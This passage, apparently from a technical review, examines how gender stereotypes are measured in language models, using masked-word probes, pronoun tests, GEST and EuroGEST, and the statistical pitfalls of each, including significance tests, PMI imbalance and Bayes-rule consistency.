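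Among splits that add up to ten, only ten to none would strictly pass. Nine to one gives a chi-squared value of 12.8 and p = 0.0003, which seems to pass, but the chi-squared test is only an approximation with so few prompts. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.0011 for the same split.

Parra's word comparisons look weak by this standard. Suppose "led" appeared in the list for eight "he" prompts and four "she" prompts, making it twice as frequent for men. The p-value would be about 0.07 even before any correction.

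An encoder always gives the same predictions for the same prompt, so "chance" here refers to the choice of prompts. A significant result suggests that other prompts of the same kind would show the same lean, but prompts of a different kind may not.

The ordinary chi-squared test also treats all the prompts as unrelated, although each "he" prompt is paired with a "she" prompt that differs only in the pronoun. McNemar's test uses these pairs. It ignores the frames in which a word appears for both genders or for neither, and tests whether the word appears more often for one gender in the remaining frames. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and "beautiful" appears in 40 of the "he" prompts and 52 of the "she" prompts. The ordinary test gives p = 0.09. But if those 40 frames are all among the 52, then changing the pronoun made a difference in 12 frames, always in the same direction. That would happen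 by chance about once in 2,000 times. The ordinary test does not detect the effect because "beautiful" suits some frames and not others, and this variation hides the effect of the pronoun.

The ordinary test is a reasonable choice for DisCo's names because "Maria" has no male counterpart, whereas nouns such as "poet" and "poetess" come in pairs.

Both tests reduce each prediction to a yes or a no, so the results depend on an arbitrary cutoff (the top three words in DisCo, the top five in Parra's study). A tester who has the probabilities could instead compare each word's log probabilities using the signed-rank test that Parra used for pronouns.

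Another remedy is to group the words into categories before testing them. Five categories require five tests instead of 50, and words like "pretty", "lovely" and "gorgeous", each too rare to test separately, can give a clear result together.

### Adjectives in 20 Spanish encoders

In *MarIA and BETO are sexist*, Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2023) had 20 encoders that handle Spanish predict the masked word in a sentence. They combined eight sentence frames with 12 pairs of subjects, such as "he" and "she" or "my grandfather" and "my grandmother", to get 96 pairs of sentences. One frame translates as "He got the job because he is very [MASK]". They took the ten most probable words for each sentence, which gave 960 per gender from each model, and used a tagger to keep only the descriptive adjectives.

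Unlike Parra, they reported what share of the predicted words they kept. In the best model, the share was 92% for male subjects and 91% for female ones. In RoBERTalex, which was trained on legal texts, it was 27% and 25%, so its results rest on much less evidence.

Both sentences in the one pair given in full mean "The teacher is the most [MASK]". The predictions come from the base version of MarIA, a RoBERTa model trained on Spanish web pages.

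| Rank | After "El maestro" (male) | Probability | After "La maestra" (female) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wise | 0.316 | important | 0.060 |
| 2 | big | 0.130 | big | 0.054 |
| 3 | strong | 0.094 | intelligent | 0.040 |
| 4 | intelligent | 0.041 | pretty | 0.037 |
| 5 | important | 0.039 | beautiful | 0.035 |
| 6 | clever | 0.029 | lovely | 0.035 |
| 7 | tough | 0.013 | wise | 0.033 |
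| 8 | demanding | 0.010 | strong | 0.024 |
| 9 | loyal | 0.010 | bad | 0.023 |
| 10 | teacher | 0.009 | gorgeous | 0.022 |

Four of the ten words predicted for the female teacher describe appearance, and none of those for the male teacher do. An analysis limited to words predicted for both teachers would have missed this difference. It would have shown that "wise" is almost ten times as probable for the man and that "intelligent" is about equally probable for both.

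The ten male words have a combined probability of 0.69, compared with 0.36 for the ten female words, so the model spreads its predictions for the female teacher over a wider range of words. One sentence cannot establish a general pattern, but this difference might explain why most of the words that leaned toward one gender in Parra's study leaned male.

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues sorted the adjectives by hand, in three rounds, until they largely agreed. They tried three schemes. The first classifies adjectives by whether they describe something visible and whether they are positive. The second, from personality psychology, separates love from status and acceptance from rejection, so it is the closest of the three to communion and agency. The third uses five of the broad meaning classes known as supersenses: body, behaviour, feeling, mind and social.

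The researchers calculated two indices for each category. For the rank index, they gave ten points to a model's first word, nine to its second and so on, added up the points for the words in the category, and divided the total by the number of adjectives in the category. They then subtracted the result for female subjects from the result for male subjects, so a negative index means a female lean. They calculated the probability index the same way, using the model's probabilities instead of points.

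This division can make the scores misleading. The four words about looks in the table earn 7, 6, 5 and 1 points, an average of 4.75. If the model had put a single word about looks first for the male teacher, his average would be 10, and he would seem to be the one the model judges by appearance. This problem arises only if the researchers counted adjectives separately for each gender, which their formula doesn't specify. Their charts for three of the models show more body adjectives for women, so at least in those models the averaging didn't create the result.

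Body words leaned female in all 20 models by rank and in 19 by probability. This result is much more consistent than any in Parra's comparison of individual adjectives, although the models are not all independent. Seven are variants of BERTIN, and several others are cut-down versions of multilingual BERT.

No other category showed nearly as clear a pattern. Behaviour words were much more probable for men in 11 models, but much more probable for women in four. Social words were slightly more probable for men, and words for feelings were fairly balanced. Under the scheme based on love and status, some well-known models linked men with high status or women with love, but the researchers found no general pattern. They concluded that the scheme wasn't very useful, partly because many adjectives didn't clearly belong in one class. The study is therefore strong evidence that Spanish encoders associate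 women with appearance, but weak evidence that they associate men with agency or women with warmth.

### The same question in text generators

Text generators also associate women with appearance. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers had the model continue prompts like "He was very" and "She would be described as" 800 times each. They looked for adjectives and adverbs that were more common with one gender. "Beautiful" occurred 158 times with female pronouns, compared with an average of about 24 for descriptive words, and "gorgeous" and "petite" were also among the ten words most associated with women. The ten words most associated with men were more varied and included "lazy", "jolly" and "eccentric". The tagging was rough, since the male list also contains the verbs "protect" and "survive". The only adverb on either list is "mostly", so the test produced no real evidence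 about adverbs.

Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2026), in *From Body to Mind*, later ran a similar adjective test on 20 Spanish text generators with between 760 million and 11 billion parameters. The generators again associated women with more words about the body and men with more words about behaviour. They also linked women with feelings and men with the mind. At least the result for feelings differs from the earlier one, in which most encoders were balanced in that category.

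The words an encoder fills in may reveal its associations less completely than the text a generator writes. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, tested seven categories of stereotypes about women and compared each model's output with its internal vectors. For the chat version of LLaMA 2, which wrote short stories, output and vectors correlated moderately (r = 0.55). For BERT, which filled in masked words, the correlation was 0.39 and just missed significance (p = 0.054). The difference could come from the task as much as from the models, since a story can express many more associations than a single word.

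### How grammatical gender complicates the test

Spanish nouns have a grammatical gender, masculine or feminine, and articles and most adjectives agree with it. When a noun refers to a person, its gender usually matches the person's. In English, a tester can change "he" to "she" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. In Spanish, all four words change when "este hombre, el secretario" (this man, the secretary) becomes "esta mujer, la secretaria" (this woman, the secretary). English tests that isolate the effect of one gendered word therefore can't simply be translated, which is partly why Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues wrote their own sentences.

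Agreement also affects the fills. "Guapo" and "guapa" both mean good-looking, but only one fits each sentence, so comparing the lists directly would show a gender difference for almost every adjective with two forms. Sorting words by meaning or reducing them to their dictionary forms avoids this. Neither method helps if the tokenizer keeps the masculine form whole but splits the feminine one, because the feminine form then cannot appear as a fill.

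Some masculine and feminine nouns also differ in meaning. "Maestro" can mean a master of a craft or an art, while "maestra" more often means a schoolteacher. This could be one reason MarIA strongly prefers "wise" for the man. Pronouns can be ambiguous too. In the frame "Lo describiría como [MASK]", "lo" can mean "him" or "it", so the predicted word may describe a thing.

Spanish writers also use masculine nouns for people in general. An encoder has therefore learned about "el profesor" partly from sentences about teachers of either sex, so comparing "el profesor" with "la profesora" partly compares teachers in general with female teachers. Readers don't necessarily take such masculine forms as neutral. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which French and German readers tended to interpret masculine plurals as referring to men, even for jobs that people associate with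 women. English readers, who had no such endings, followed the stereotype of the job.

A tester can separate grammar from stereotype more easily in a language where the two can vary independently. Dutch has both "verpleger", a male or neutral word for a nurse, and the female "verpleegster". Klein and colleagues used such pairs to vary the subject's gender and the form of the job title separately, for example by putting both neutral and female job titles after "the woman". Spanish allows this less often, because most job titles have to match the person's gender.

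The alternative is to remove grammatical gender from the model's vectors. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, collected about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for inanimate things, whose gender is almost purely grammatical. They took the difference between the average masculine vector and the average feminine vector as the direction of grammatical gender. Removing this direction from the vectors of BETO, a Spanish BERT, eliminated 98% of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things, but left 92% of the gap between job pairs such as "actor" and "actriz". In the other encoders they tested, 76% to 83% of the job gap remained.

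These figures suggest that encoders store the gender of people largely separately from the gender of nouns. However, the paper is unclear about how it measured the remaining gaps. One passage says the gaps were measured along the direction that had just been removed, where they would be zero by definition. Only a later passage gives a definition that fits the published scores. Xiao and Li also worked only with vectors, so it is unknown whether removing the direction would change which adjectives BETO predicts for women.

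### Words predicted beside politicians' names

Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, gave models only a name and a blank instead of a full sentence. They used the names of about 250,000 politicians from the database Wikidata and placed the blank before or after the name, depending on the language. The experiment covered Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with 11 English models and five multilingual ones. They kept only the predicted adjectives and verbs, and reduced each one to its dictionary form so that gendered endings would not count as bias.

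They dropped the sentence because even a short one can influence which words the model predicts. Spanish, for example, has two verbs for "to be", and a frame with "está" favors words for temporary states, while one with "es" favors words for lasting qualities. But a bare name does little to prompt a description of the person. The word next to a name is often a title, a place or another name, and "Bella" is among the words most strongly associated with women in the English results.

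To measure the link between a word and a gender, Stańczak and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, gender) = log( P(word beside names of that gender) / P(word beside any name) )

A PMI of zero means a word is as common beside names of a given gender as beside names in general. "Blonde" has a PMI of 1.7 for women and −2.2 for men. If the logarithms are natural, the word is about 5.5 times as common beside women's names as beside all names, and about a ninth as common beside men's.

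PMI scores can go much higher for women than for men because about 82% of the politicians in the English data are men. A word that the models predicted only beside men's names would be about 1.2 times as common there as overall, which is a PMI of 0.2, while a word predicted only beside women's names would have a PMI of 1.7. The male score of 0.2 for "capitalist" is therefore as high as a male score can get, although it looks negligible.

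The difference between a word's two scores doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how common the word is beside each gender's names. By that measure, "blonde" is about 49 times as common beside women's names as beside men's, and "capitalist" is about 37 times as common beside men's. When Stańczak and colleagues ranked the adjectives by this difference, 13 of the top 15 leaned female, including "fragile", "beautiful", "divorced" and "pregnant". The other two, "bolshevik" and "capitalist", leaned male. Some of the female-leaning words, such as "stormy" and "translucent", don't match any obvious belief about women and may be a side effect of the bare prompt.

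The imbalance also casts doubt on the study's conclusion that the models often use men's words for women but seldom use women's words for men. The evidence is that men's words deviate less from the general pattern, but most of the names are men's, so the general pattern is bound to be close to the pattern for men. The figures for "capitalist" and "bolshevik" show that some male words very rarely appear with women's names.

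When sorted by meaning, the English adjectives partly matched the results of the Spanish studies. Some models associated positive words about the mind, such as "intelligent", and negative words about feelings, such as "angry", more strongly with men. These differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 13 categories tested. The association with positive words about the mind fits the stereotype of the competent man. The association with negative feelings conflicts with the stereotype that women are more emotional, unless anger is treated as a form of male assertiveness.

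#### Positive and negative words in seven languages

Stańczak and colleagues then asked whether the words were favourable. They adapted a statistical model from a study of books to find the 100 adjectives most strongly associated with each gender, and classified them using lists of positive and negative words for each language. The table gives the shares that their analysis implies for multilingual BERT.

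| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% | 46% | 45% |
| English | 40% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| French | 33% | 39% | 32% | 31% |
| Hindi | 30% | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% | 48% | 41% |

In English, women get the more favourable words. In Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, men do. The words for women in Russian are both more positive and more negative, and Chinese shows no clear difference. (The French figure for positive words about women assumes a misplaced decimal point in the paper, since the printed value would make the share negative.)

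The paper also states that French words are often more negative for men, but its figures show the opposite. The error probably arose because the analysis compares each language with Arabic. In French, men get more negative words than they do in Arabic, but fewer than women do in French.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between men and women in the same language, because the sentiment lists differ in quality. When Stańczak and colleagues used the lists to classify whole sentences, the French one did worst relative to the best existing system. Converting words to their dictionary forms also didn't fully separate grammar from meaning. The words for women in Spanish include "fundadora" (a female founder) and "amiga" (a female friend), which kept their feminine endings.

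A favourable word can still express a stereotype. Stańczak and colleagues suspect that the English result comes from a few strongly positive words for women, such as "beloved" and "marry". The positive words for men include "bold", "renowned" and "independent". A measure that records only whether words are positive would rate a model as fair even if it called women lovely and men independent.

When the names belong to real politicians, a model that predicts "divorced" or "dead" beside a name may simply have learned a fact about that person. Names also carry information about nationality and ethnicity as well as gender. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that individual facts should largely average out over so many names. That is plausible for a word like "beautiful" but less so for "bolshevik", because most politicians of the Bolshevik period were men.

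#### Larger and smaller models

Stańczak and colleagues concluded that larger models are not significantly more biased than smaller ones, contrary to what *StereoSet* had found. Webster and colleagues also found no consistent trend with size in BERT. Their noun scores rose from 0.2 in the two smallest models to 1.0 in the largest, but their name scores went up and down.

The politicians data only partly support the conclusion. In the English models, the share of negative words was higher for men than for women, by about 11 percentage points at the base size and 7 at the large size. In the largest version of ALBERT, the gap was about 20 points. Only ALBERT comes in that size, so the wider gap could be due to its size or to something else about that model. All these figures measure sentiment, which is a crude measure of stereotypes. The words a larger model predicts could be equally positive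 for both genders and still be more stereotyped.

### The missing verbs and adverbs

Most of this evidence concerns adjectives. DisCo tested verbs only after "likes to", and the Spanish studies left them out. Stańczak and colleagues collected verbs but report few results for them; one example is "arrest" for male politicians in Russian. None of these experiments set out to test adverbs in an encoder, so none is closely comparable to Parra's small set of adverb prompts.

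A different kind of study suggests that a word's part of speech itself matters to its gender association. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) compared word classes in 12 models. Verbs were 0.29 standard deviations more male than nouns, and adverbs 0.33, while adjectives had no male lean. The paper connects this with the stereotype that men act and women don't. If the same holds for encoders, a male lean among predicted verbs is partly a property of verbs in general. A tester would then have to compare "led" with other verbs, such as "attended" or "helped", before treating its male lean as evidence of a stereotype about leadership.

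## Predicting a person's gender from traits and actions

A tester can also fix the verb or adjective and have the model predict the gender. In "[MASK] led the meeting", the tester compares the probabilities of "he" and "she", as in an occupation test. Unlike a lexical probe, this test can easily cover verbs that are rare or several tokens long, because the verb is in the prompt and doesn't have to appear among the model's top five words. But the model's general preference for "he" affects every result.

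### How the two directions are related

Within one sentence frame, Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of prediction:

odds of "he" given the word = P(he)/P(she) × P(word given "he")/P(word given "she")

The first ratio is the prior odds, the model's preference for "he" while the verb is hidden. A lexical probe measures the second ratio. Suppose that in the frame "[PERSON] [VERB] the meeting" a model assigns "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3 with the verb hidden. These numbers and the word probabilities in the table are invented.

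| Verb | P(verb given "he") | P(verb given "she") | Ratio | Share of "he" once the verb is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| led | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 82% |
| smiled | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.67 | 61% |
| chaired | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 2 | 82% |

For "led", the products are 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for "he" and 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 for "she", so "he" gets 82% of the total. For "smiled", they are 0.007 and 0.0045, so "he" gets 61%, even though the verb is 1.5 times as probable after "she" as after "he". A tester who looked only at the more probable pronoun would call both verbs male. With prior odds of seven to three, "she" becomes the more probable pronoun only when the verb is more than 2.3 times as probable after "she" as after "he".

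The useful figure is the change from 70%. "Led" raises the share of "he" and "smiled" lowers it. Kurita and colleagues' corrected score measures this change. In a model that obeys Bayes' rule, the score is 0.69 for "led" and −0.41 for "smiled", the same as the logarithm of the ratio from the lexical probe. The two match because "he" raises the probability of "led" by the same factor as "led" raises the probability of "he", a symmetry that Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) set out in *CONTESTS*.

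The two tests can still give different results for a word like "chaired". It is as strongly associated with men as "led" is, but it is a hundred times rarer, so it would never appear among the five most likely verbs. A lexical probe finds words that are both common and gendered, while a pronoun test can detect an association with any word the tester thinks to try.

### Why an encoder need not obey the rule

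A masked language model makes a separate prediction for each masked sentence, and nothing in its training forces these predictions to agree. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that such models don't explicitly define a joint distribution over whole texts. When two words are masked at once, the model treats them as independent of each other, given the visible words.

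The problem is easiest to see with two pronouns and two verbs, which make four possible sentences. Their probabilities must add up to one, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. But a masked model restricted to these words gives four: the probability of "he" given "led", of "he" given "smiled", of "led" given "he" and of "led" given "she". In a coherent distribution, any three of these determine the fourth, but the model's fourth number can be different. Young and colleagues count the free numbers for a full vocabulary and find that, for a ten-token sentence, the predictions with one word masked contain about ten times as many as a coherent distribution.

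The four numbers agree only if

(odds of "led" over "smiled" after "he") / (the same odds after "she") = (odds of "he" over "she" with "led") / (the same odds with "smiled")

In the invented example, both sides of the equation equal 3. This check needs no estimate of the prior, so it is convenient for testing an encoder. Young and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa with 7,431 sets of phrases from web text, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". They calculated one of the equation's eight probabilities from the other seven and compared it with the one RoBERTa gave. The two typically differed by a factor of 2.3 in the base model and 2.2 in the large one. The calculated value accumulates the errors of seven others, so a single prediction is probably off by less. Even so, the discrepancy is as large as many of the reported gender differences. A verb that RoBERTa predicts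 twice as often for men might not shift the pronoun at all when the tester reverses the prompt.

Random errors would largely cancel over many sentences. Wagner and colleagues looked for errors that lean in one direction, which would not cancel. They hid two neighbouring words and calculated the probability of the pair twice, filling the left word first and then the right word first. For "he led", the two calculations would be

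P("he" with both hidden) × P("led" after "he")

P("led" with both hidden) × P("he" before "led")

They tested RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, the small masked model inside ELECTRA (another encoder) and several text generators, and included news articles published after the models were trained. All the models were inconsistent, but the masked models were less so than the generators, and the larger masked models less so than the smaller ones. Neither study looked specifically at gender, so the size of the error for pronouns and verbs is unknown. A researcher with access to the model can measure it with a few extra queries, and should do so before treating a lexical probe and a pronoun test as measures of the same association.

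### The male default

One way to define the male default is as the prior odds in Bayes' rule. The size of this default varies considerably with the model and the sentence frame. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (Sabir and Sharma, 2025) compared models on three sets of English sentences about people at work. BERT's male share was 67%, 78% and 79%. The human figures for the same sentences were 54%, 49% and 58%, so the wording explains little of BERT's preference.

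Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm Through Model Adaptation*, separated the default from the effect of the job in LLaMA, a family of text generators from Meta. They gave the models prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and took the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" as the next word. They had two human ratings for each job, both running from −1 (female) to 1 (male). One records the stereotype, and the other records whether the word is male or female by definition. They then fitted the equation

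P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype + b × definition + c

The constant c is the male default, the predicted difference for a job that is neutral on both ratings. In the smallest model, a was 0.235, b was 0.320 and c was 0.072. "Lifeguard" has a stereotype rating of 0.6 and a definition rating of zero, so the equation predicts that "he" will lead by 21 percentage points (0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072). Seven of those points come from the default. The actual lead for this prompt was 15 points, with "he" at 26% and "she" at 11%. The default was about the same in the next model up and rose to between nine and ten points in the two largest.

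A strong default to one gender can hide stereotypes. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* gives the clearest example, from machine translation. "I am emotional" is neutral in English, but a Slovak translation needs either a masculine or a feminine adjective. Four commercial and open systems translating into nine Slavic languages used the masculine form for 86% of sentences that expressed a stereotype about men and 70% of those that expressed one about women. The systems that used the masculine least showed the largest gaps between the two groups. A system that always used it would show no gap and would get a perfect score on a measure of stereotypes. Weakening the default without changing the underlying associations could therefore make a system look more stereotyped.

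### Sixteen stereotypes in GEST

The same paper introduced GEST, the largest test of this kind for traits and behaviour. Its 3,565 sentences cover 16 stereotypes, seven about women (emotional, gentle, caring, neat, social, weak, beautiful) and nine about men (tough, self-confident, professional, rational, providers, leaders, childish, sexual, strong). The researchers worked with five experts in gender theory to reduce more than a hundred narrower claims to this list. Five professional translators then wrote the sentences, and members of the research team checked them without at first knowing which stereotype each was meant to express. The sentences are more varied than those in nearly all earlier tests, which fill slots in a handful of templates.

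Every sentence is in the first person and gives no sign of the speaker's gender, for instance "I am proud of my figure because it is the result of hard work" or "I became a CEO when I was only thirty years old". The tester wraps it in one of four templates and compares the two words that could fill the gap:

- [He/She] said: "I am emotional."
- The [man/woman] said: "I am emotional."
- "I am emotional", [he/she] said.
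- "I am emotional", the [man/woman] said.

Each sentence's score is the probability of the male word divided by that of the female word. The researchers take the geometric mean of the scores for each stereotype, then the geometric mean of those results for male and female stereotypes separately. The stereotype rate is the male mean divided by the female mean, so a model with no stereotypes would score 1. This division is meant to correct for the male default. If the prior odds of "he" are the same for every sentence in a template, they multiply both means equally and cancel, just as they do when dividing the odds for "led" by the odds for "smiled".

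All 11 masked models and all 22 text generators scored above 1. The masked models' ratios averaged 1.14 for male stereotypes and 1.00 for female ones, a modest difference. If "he" and "she" were equally probable with a stereotypically female sentence, a stereotypically male one would raise the probability of "he" to about 53%.

Averaging hides much larger differences between individual stereotypes. The table gives the ratios in the first template for DistilBERT and XLM-RoBERTa-XL, the largest encoder tested.

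| Stereotype | DistilBERT | XLM-RoBERTa-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Women are beautiful | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Women are empathetic and caring | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Women are weak | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Men are sexual | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Men are providers | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Men are tough and rough | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| Men are professional | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Men are leaders | 1.46 | 1.31 |

The odds of "he" are almost twice as high for sentences about leading as for sentences about beauty in XLM-RoBERTa-XL, and about 1.4 times as high in DistilBERT. Beauty and leadership are also at or near the two ends of the range in most of the other models. The beauty result agrees with the adjectives that Spanish encoders predict for women. The leadership result is more valuable because the lexical probes had found only scattered evidence of a link between leadership and men, such as RoBERTa's male lean for "leads".

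DistilBERT's ratios depend heavily on the template. When the pronoun follows the quotation, all 16 lie between 0.85 and 0.92, with leadership at 0.89 and beauty at 0.88. A tester who used only that template would have concluded that DistilBERT has almost no stereotypes. The researchers call their results consistent across templates because the ratios correlate strongly (0.87 on average). But a correlation compares the pattern of the ratios, not how far apart they are, and an average over 33 models can hide an exception like DistilBERT.

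#### Size, and the low score of multilingual BERT

Larger models generally had higher stereotype rates, as in earlier work by Tal and colleagues. Text generators fine-tuned to follow instructions also had higher rates than their base versions, although such training often aims to make a model less harmful.

Phi-1, a generator trained only on text about programming, and multilingual BERT both scored unusually low for their size. The researchers suggest that training multilingual BERT on Wikipedia alone kept stereotypes out, but its weakness at restoring missing English words explains the low score at least as well. Covering many languages can't be the main reason, because the XLM models also cover many languages and do show stereotypes. In a parallel test on Slavic sentences, four multilingual encoders mostly scored above 1.2, and higher than they had in English. Multilingual BERT was again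 the exception, and in some languages its associations ran against the stereotype. These results give little support to Parra's claim that multilingual models are less biased.

#### Topics or beliefs

The models associated the "Men are sexual" sentences with women, although the writers meant lines such as "I only wanted to hook up" to be typical of men. In DistilBERT, these sentences had the lowest ratio of all 16 groups, lower even than the beauty sentences. The researchers suspect that the models learned from text that sexualizes women. If so, the models' predictions depend mainly on whether a sentence is about sex and little on who desires whom.

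A check on another topic gives the same impression. The researchers selected 166 sentences that expressed male stereotypes but contained a word such as "child", "family" or "partner". In the English masked models, the mean ratio for these sentences was 0.98, about the same as for female stereotypes (1.00) and well below the 1.14 for male stereotypes as a whole. A man who pays for his children's school fits the stereotype of the male provider, but the word "children" seems to outweigh that. Negation could cause similar trouble, because a sentence such as "I did not let my emotions take over" expresses male toughness but contains the word "emotions".

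A high stereotype rate shows that a model associates the vocabulary of certain topics with men or women. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned the beliefs that GEST's categories are named after. This matters for any system meant to judge people, because one that reacts to the word "children" would treat a sentence about caring for children much like one about refusing to care for them.

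The researchers also compared GEST with WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a stereotypically male or female job. Across the 11 masked models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.95. This is good evidence that models with strong gender associations for jobs also have strong ones for traits. It doesn't establish that the scores for individual stereotypes are valid too, although the paper argues that it does. The overall GEST score can correlate with WinoBias even if the scores for some stereotypes measure something else, as the one for "men are sexual" probably does. With only 11 models, general language ability could also explain much of the correlation, because a model that handles English poorly would score low on both tests.

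#### Thirty languages

In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) translated the sentences from English into 29 other European languages and used them to test 24 text generators, but no encoders. They used Google Translate, discarded translations that scored too low on an automatic quality check, and had professional translators assess a sample from each language. The translators rated these translations 90.8 out of 100 on average and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels. The results for Maltese were noticeably worse.

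In languages that mark the speaker's gender, Rowe and colleagues compared the masculine and feminine versions of the sentence. In other languages, they put the sentence in templates like those of GEST. Models tend to give masculine forms a higher probability, partly because they are more common in the training data and partly because they often need fewer tokens. To estimate this default, they averaged the masculine scores over seven female and seven male stereotypes, then measured how far each stereotype departed from the average. The method needs no extra prompts, but it assumes that the two sets of stereotypes are equally strong, which is hard to verify.

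Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. The other three, that women are weak and that men are providers or sexual, were neutral or reversed in most languages, and "men are sexual" again leaned female. The languages agree partly because their sentences are translations of the same originals, so a badly chosen sentence about men and sex, for example, could skew the results in all of them.

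Stereotyping rose with model size in every family, and instruction fine-tuning didn't reliably reduce it. The models also stereotyped more in languages they officially support than in others they had learned, which fits the link *StereoSet* found between stereotype scores and language ability.

The size of the EuroGEST scores is harder to interpret than their order. Rowe and colleagues average the log probability over all the tokens in a sentence, so the effect of one gendered word shrinks as the sentence gets longer. If "he" were four times as probable as "she" in a ten-token sentence and nothing else differed, the masculine score would be 0.53, barely above the neutral 0.5. The ratio in GEST would be 4. (The formula in the paper also has the masculine and feminine sentences the wrong way round, but the results make sense only if the actual calculation had them right.)

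### Verbs without the job

GEST's sentences mix verbs, adjectives, nouns and whole situations, so they can't show what a verb contributes by itself. Many verbs are also associated with a particular job. If a model gives "he" a high probability in a sentence containing "The surgeon operated", the cause may be "surgeon" rather than "operated". Sabir and Sharma tried to separate the effect of the verb from that of the job with a dataset called GenderLexicon. ChatGPT wrote its 837 distinct sentences, which follow the pattern of "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by [him/her]", and three people corrected them. A second version replaces the job with "someone".

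They took the probability of each pronoun from GPT-2 XL, a text generator, and adjusted it to emphasize one word in the sentence:

score = P(pronoun)^(1 − similarity)

The similarity between the pronoun and the chosen word, such as "him" and "crafted", comes from a separate set of word vectors, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever the sentence. The more similar the two words, the smaller the exponent and the higher the score. The researchers then calculated the share of the score that went to the male pronoun, and repeated the calculation with five sets of vectors. Two of these, GN-GloVe and DD-GloVe, are versions altered to reduce bias.

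| Vectors used to emphasize the verb | Male share, job kept | Male share, "someone" |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 XL alone) | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| word2vec | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| GloVe | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| GN-GloVe | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| DD-GloVe | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Sabir and Sharma conclude that action verbs are biased towards men. The table doesn't support this, because the result depends on which vectors the formula uses. With the job in place, the verbs lean male with three sets of vectors and female with the other two, and only GloVe puts the male share more than three points above one half. With "someone" in place of the job, the male share is below one half with all five sets. Compared with GPT-2 XL alone, emphasizing the verb raises the male share with GloVe and GN-GloVe and lowers it or leaves it unchanged with the rest.

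The verbs gave more uniform results in two older datasets, WinoBias and a similar one called WinoGender. GPT-2 XL on its own had male shares of 77% in WinoBias and 76% in WinoGender. Emphasizing the verb raised these shares with all five sets of vectors, to between 81% and 93% in WinoBias and between 89% and 98% in WinoGender. Emphasizing the job lowered them in every case. But the experiment didn't test a control word with no plausible link to gender, such as "today", so it is unclear whether the increase has anything to do with verbs.

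Another problem with the formula is that a given difference in similarity has a larger effect when the pronouns are less probable. The relative difference between the scores can therefore change with how well any pronoun fits the gap, even if the verb stays the same. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 for "him" and 0.25 for "her". The score for "him" is 12% higher if both pronouns have a probability of 0.1, and 26% higher if both have a probability of 0.01.

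The choice of "someone" as the subject affects the result even more than the choice of vectors. When Sabir and Sharma ran GPT-J, a larger text generator, on the sentences without any adjustment, the male share was 53% with the job, 41% with "someone" and 65% with "person". The last two sentences name no job and mean nearly the same, yet their male shares differ by 24 points. The five sets of vectors in the table differ by at most 9 points with the job and 15 with "someone". Replacing the job with another subject therefore doesn't isolate the verb, because the new subject has its own association with gender.

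The paper uses BERT only as a baseline for whole sentences, so GenderLexicon has not yet produced an estimate of what a verb contributes in an encoder.

### Verbs inside job templates

A better way to isolate a verb's effect is to keep the jobs and average over them. Limisiewicz and colleagues did this almost by accident, while preparing to use an existing set of prompts in which each job appears with a series of verbs ("The nurse yelled because", "The nurse cried because"). For each verb, they averaged how much the model favored "he" over "she" across all the jobs. Since every verb had the same jobs, differences between the averages must come from the verbs or from the rest of the template.

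The differences were large enough that the researchers dropped five templates. "Yelled", "was promoted", "was fired" and "slept" all strongly favoured "he". "Cried", "wanted", "desired" and "stayed up" favoured "he" only slightly, and the researchers describe them as female-related because LLaMA leans male in general. As with "smiled" in the invented example, "he" still leads, but by less than it would with another verb.

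"Yelled" and "cried" fit familiar stereotypes about anger and tears. The others fit stereotypes less well. "Was promoted" and "was fired" both lean male, and associating men with success would explain only the first. Both may lean male because writers mention men's employment more often. No obvious stereotype links sleeping with men and staying up late with women.

The pronoun in these prompts also comes after "because", where it needn't refer to the subject. In "The nurse yelled because he", "he" could be a patient who had fallen. Part of the male lean for "yelled" might therefore come from pronouns that refer to the person being yelled at. With "was promoted", the pronoun more likely refers to the person with the job. The prompts were designed for text generators, but an encoder could use them too, and a frame like "[MASK] yelled" would remove the ambiguity.

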